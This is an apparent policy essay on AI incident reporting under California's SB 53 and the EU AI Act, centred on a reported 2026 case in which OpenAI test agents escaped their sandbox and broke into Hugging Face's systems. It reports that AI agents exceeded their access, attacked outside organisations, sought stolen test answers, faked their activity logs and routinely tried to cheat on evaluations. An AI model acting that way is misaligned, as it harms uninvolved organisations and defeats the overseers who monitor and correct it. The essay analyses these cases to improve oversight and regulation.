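Under SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a *critical safety incident* to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The New York and Illinois laws define these incidents identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. There are four categories:

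1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A *catastrophic risk* comes true and causes harm. The threshold for a catastrophe is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

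The report can be short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. A large developer that breaks the law risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

Large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. They are confidential, and Cal OES must restrict them to staff who need to see them. The state could learn from them about dangers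 that no other American law makes companies disclose before release, but only if companies assess those dangers.

The European reporting duty applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most capable ones. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes this duty from the one in Article 73, which covers "high-risk" systems such as hiring software. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, with no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The Commission has published a reporting template and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

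### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The agents left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

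Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI research model. OpenAI's investigation found that the research model was the main driver, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About 700 agents took part, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

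The public learned all this from the victim and the developer. OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic told a California Assembly hearing on 10 August that it had reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. An outside company had mistakenly left the test environments connected to the internet. Meta disclosed a similar incident.

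### Applying SB 53 to the breach

Arnold and Llerena found that three of California's four categories clearly did not apply because each requires actual harm. Nobody had died or been injured, so the third category did not apply even if OpenAI had lost control of its models. The damage was also far below $1 billion.

The fourth category requires no injury, but all its conditions must hold at once, and one of them is deception. The agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving OpenAI, but they might just have used every available means to finish the task. In July nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

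Another condition is that the behaviour happened outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED reads this as excluding the incident, because OpenAI was running a safety evaluation at the time. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking inside a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, since the law excludes deceptive behaviour only when the test was designed to elicit that particular behaviour.

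The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that can carry out a long attack by itself could plainly do more damage, but many other improvements in capability also increase the damage a model could do, and stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass injury. Arnold and Llerena concluded that it was unclear whether the law covered the incident.

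At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether Cal OES had received any reports through its portal. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He also acknowledged that what the state knew about these incidents came from voluntary disclosure. Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, but Snow had described these incidents as the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models breaking into uninvolved companies by themselves, and a reporting law meant to warn the state about new dangers should cover the first such case.

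### A report that needs its own findings

A developer has to report under the fourth category only after somebody has established that the model was deceptive and that the incident shows an increased risk of catastrophe. An investigation would try to establish both of these after a report. As Arnold and Llerena argue, reporting is meant to produce that information, so the law should not require it in advance. This requirement creates a small version of the evidence bootstrapping problem.

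On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published theirs. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That is direct evidence of deception, the point on which Arnold and Llerena had been unsure. It became public 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure and 16 days after Snow's statement, when the state had already taken a position. The evidence does not settle whether catastrophic risk had materially increased, so the incident might still not qualify.

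The Standing General Order on car crashes avoids this problem because its triggers are things a company can observe, such as an airbag deployment, so the company does not have to decide whether its software was at fault. An equivalent trigger for AI might be a model's use of a computer, account or network that its developer had not authorised it to use. The developer could send a brief notice within days and explain the cause later.

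Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on the events most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. These include events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. This definition is much broader than SB 53's, although the company would again judge what counts as "unexpected". They therefore want an agency to have the power to refine the definition as it learns which events matter.

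A trigger based on unauthorised access could also have produced an earlier warning. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Axios reports that the company saw warning signs weeks before the breach. A report within 15 days could have reached Cal OES in June. The office had no power to stop the tests, but it could have asked what OpenAI was doing to contain its agents.

### What voluntary disclosure left out

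OpenAI published far more than SB 53 would have required. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the company's promised account would probably be more helpful than a report under the law. But voluntary disclosure let OpenAI decide what outsiders could examine. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could study only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the irregular activity had begun in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

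Those limits exclude several of the questions that Arnold and Llerena think a regulator should be able to ask:

- How did the developer detect the incident, and how long did that take?
- Had it seen similar behaviour before?
- How quickly did it tell the victim?
- Under what safeguards will it restart the tests?

The research organisations studied the models' behaviour and could still provide good evidence about it. Their reports are much weaker evidence about OpenAI as an organisation. When a regulator is deciding whether to trust a company's next test, evidence about the company may matter more than evidence about its models.

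State attorneys general also tried to get answers. CyberScoop reports that 15 of them wrote to OpenAI for more details and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. California's attorney general also announced an investigation. Officials can use these powers to get information that SB 53 does not cover, but each investigation starts from a single event, and they do not produce the same information from every developer.

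OpenAI said in September that the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended model behaviour, according to PYMNTS. Without one, even willing companies will disclose different things, so nobody can combine their disclosures.

### The European duty in practice

European law does better on severity but has a gap in its coverage of internal models. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55's duties begin once a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI had never released the research model chiefly responsible for the breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable anyway but future ones may not be. If a developer tests a new model for months before releasing it, the reporting duty could therefore fail to cover the most dangerous period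 of its work.

Companies also seem unsure which incidents are serious enough to report. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. OpenAI did file a report on agents that had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The reporting duty came into play only after outside researchers had discovered that incident.

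The European AI Office, which enforces these rules, can ask questions without waiting for a report. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

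The AI Office's power to question companies is probably more useful than the companies' duty to report incidents, because a company cannot avoid a question by deciding that an incident was minor. The Office can also fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But it has to know enough to ask, and its unit for the most advanced models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web.

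### How many reports regulators have received

There is no official count for California yet, and Snow gave no number when Bauer-Kahan asked. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. For Europe, the wiki report is the only one the Commission has publicly confirmed in these cases, but there may be others.

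California's first incident count will be hard for outsiders to interpret because it will give only anonymised totals. A total of zero could mean that no serious incidents happened, that developers failed to notice them, or that developers noticed them but decided they did not qualify. Cal OES could make the count more informative by also publishing how many incidents it learned of from other sources and why each fell outside the law.

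The quarterly summaries will be even less visible than the incident reports. The annual report covers only critical safety incidents, and SB 53 exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from public records requests. The law expressly lets Cal OES pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise such restrictions, arguing that assessments of unreleased models may contain the information that matters most to national security and that federal agencies are better placed than a state office to act on it.

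### Proposals to widen the law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, an AI law it had lobbied against in 2025. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It would define an incident as model behaviour that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose that organisation's confidential information.

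That definition is a clear improvement because it would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring deaths or proof of deception. But it would miss the early warning signs inside OpenAI's own network, which involved no third party. It might also miss agents taking over a public wiki, since they may not compromise any confidential information. A regulator that received reports only of successful or near-successful attacks on outsiders would still learn of many failures late.

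In November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026). The report presents SB 53 as a way to address the evidence dilemma by having developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while the government checks their claims. This approach comes from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but say California must make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. They also want stronger outside evaluation and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers now works for Cal OES and another for Anthropic, so the recommendations come partly from people close to both sides of the reporting.

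California's government went further eight days later. It recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, as summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, report more kinds of incident, and have a verified way to shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap the use of AI to design its successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

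The shutdown power would depend heavily on the reporting rules. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, so a report that arrives 15 days later could help with an investigation but not with an emergency. The state would need an immediate alert from the developer or the victim, and a clear rule about which evidence justifies a shutdown order. With independent testing, the state would no longer have to rely on a company to choose the investigators and set their limits.

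### Objections to wider reporting

The usual objection is cost. OpenAI says that stronger security for training and evaluation has required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that similar requirements could protect established developers from smaller competitors. This concern is fair for compulsory monitoring, which needs staff and computing power, but much weaker for reporting, because a company that can afford to train a frontier model has the resources to write a few pages about an incident.

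Several overlapping laws could still create needless work. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks in place of compliance with state rules. SB 53 partly allows this by letting Cal OES accept a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent, but no comprehensive federal AI law exists and the provision does not cover the European law. A shared reporting form for all four authorities would address most of the objection without reducing what they learn.

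Developers also worry that a detailed report could reveal trade secrets or describe a weakness that attackers could use before anyone had fixed it. SB 53 addresses this by keeping reports out of public records and requiring officials to consider security before they share them. This means outside researchers cannot check the state's conclusions. Arnold and Llerena point out that outsiders identified many of the important questions about the Hugging Face breach, and could do so only because the two companies had made it public. A delayed public summary of each incident would still allow some outside scrutiny.

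Broader triggers could also produce too many reports. METR had found before the breach that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and OpenAI told the Assembly that its investigation covered billions of agent actions. If every attempt to cheat required its own report, a small office would spend its time reading about trivial ones. Developers could instead send periodic totals for routine misbehaviour, and individual reports when a model affects an outsider or gains unauthorised access. Arnold and Llerena support periodic and combined reports for many events, partly because a company dealing with an incident has more urgent work than writing reports.

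The hardest objection to answer is that reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for problems. The 15-day period begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never searches its logs may never have to report. A similar difficulty arises with carmakers, whose duty begins when they are notified of a crash. For AI developers, the summaries of internal risk add another incentive not to look. Arnold and Llerena note that a duty triggered by an assessment rewards a company for skipping the assessment or doing it badly.

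The summer's events suggest that this is a real danger. Anthropic found its three cases only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to search. In its July account, KQED warned that silence from Meta and others did not mean that they had no similar incidents, and Meta disclosed one soon afterwards. A company with poor monitoring would have looked safer than Anthropic throughout. Regulators can address this by requiring a minimum amount of monitoring and risk assessment, so that companies no longer benefit from failing to look for problems. They should also penalize companies for concealment and carelessness, not for finding a problem.

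The definition of "frontier model" also affects which incidents developers must report. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about models that fall outside it. Anthropic told the hearing that one of the models in its incidents was not a frontier model.

### Why incident databases cannot measure risk

Researchers do not have to wait for official reports, because public databases already collect accounts of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news coverage, had about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 related reports by October 2025. But the number of reports depends on three things:

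reports = amount of use × harms per unit of use × share of harms that somebody reports

A database supplies only the left side, so a rise in reports could come from any of the three.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how much this matters. They compared the database's incidents involving automated vehicles with the collisions that companies had to report to the California DMV. News coverage tracked the collisions poorly. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 would mean a perfect match, and allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.199.

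Abraham and colleagues also used each source to sort months into phases, such as rapid expansion or a steady level of harm. The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. On the usual scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, that is (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7), or 0.06. A regulator who had only the database would have learned almost nothing about when collisions became more common.

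The comparison is slightly unfair to the database, because it records newsworthy events and many DMV collisions are minor. The database also covers incidents outside California. But news coverage of chatbots and AI agents is unlikely to be more complete than coverage of cars, which have number plates and crash where people can see them.

The number of vehicle incidents in the database stayed roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incident count reflects growing use rather than growing danger. The fall in the rate was not statistically significant, so the data do not establish that the cars became safer.

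Nobody records how much people use tools for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Abraham and colleagues therefore counted the *stars*, or bookmarks, that eight popular deepfake programs had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, and gave older stars less weight. Stars measure interest among programmers rather than use, since one person may star a program and never run it while another makes a thousand fake videos with it. The researchers accept that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk per use.

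One proposal for handling incomplete incident data borrows from public health, where officials have to act on incomplete counts of disease. A panel of experts would combine incident data with knowledge of the technology, then declare which phase a type of harm had reached. This could help a government decide where to look first. But the panel's judgement would depend partly on the missing information, so it cannot replace an incident rate when a regulator has to decide whether one model is safer than another.

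### What to divide by

No single denominator suits every use of AI, because the harms arise in different ways. The following are possible starting points.

| Harm | Possible denominator | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice | Conversations about health | Developer |
| Break-ins by AI agents | Hours that agents run with internet access | Developer or business that runs them |
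| Escapes during testing | Test runs, grouped by type of environment | Developer or outside tester |
| Fraud with cloned voices | Adults in the population | Government survey |

Whether incidents are counted per task or per hour can reverse a trend. Suppose agents cause 10 break-ins during a million tasks one year and 20 during a million tasks the next, while the average task grows from one hour to four. The rate per task has doubled, but the rate per hour has halved. A business deciding whether to give an agent a task needs the rate per task, while a regulator comparing how reliably two models behave may prefer the rate per hour. Developers should therefore report both tasks and hours.

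Anthropic's search found three cases in 141,000 logs, or one in 47,000, which is one of the few public figures with both a count and a denominator. Because the count is so small, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about one in 230,000 to one in 16,000. But a model in a properly sealed environment has little opportunity to attack an outsider, so most of those logs may provide little evidence of how it behaves when it can. In the AISI exercise described earlier, Mythos 5 had internet access and went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs. The useful denominator is the number of runs with a route to the internet, which Anthropic did not give at the hearing.

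The conditions of use matter as much as the amount of use in interpreting incident rates. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. A rate from internal tests could therefore greatly overstate the danger to ordinary users, and a rate from public use could hide the danger during testing. Developers would have to report the two rates separately, along with the model version and the safeguards in place.

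Developers that run models on their own computers already have most of these numbers in their logs, and they could send regulators monthly totals without revealing what anyone typed. Nobody has such logs for models with published weights, which people can run in private. For those models, governments could regularly ask a random sample of adults whether they had lost money to a cloned voice. The survey would give a rate of victims per thousand people, and it would count many who never told the police. It would miss victims who did not realise the voice was fake, and it could not identify the model, but it could show whether the harm was growing.
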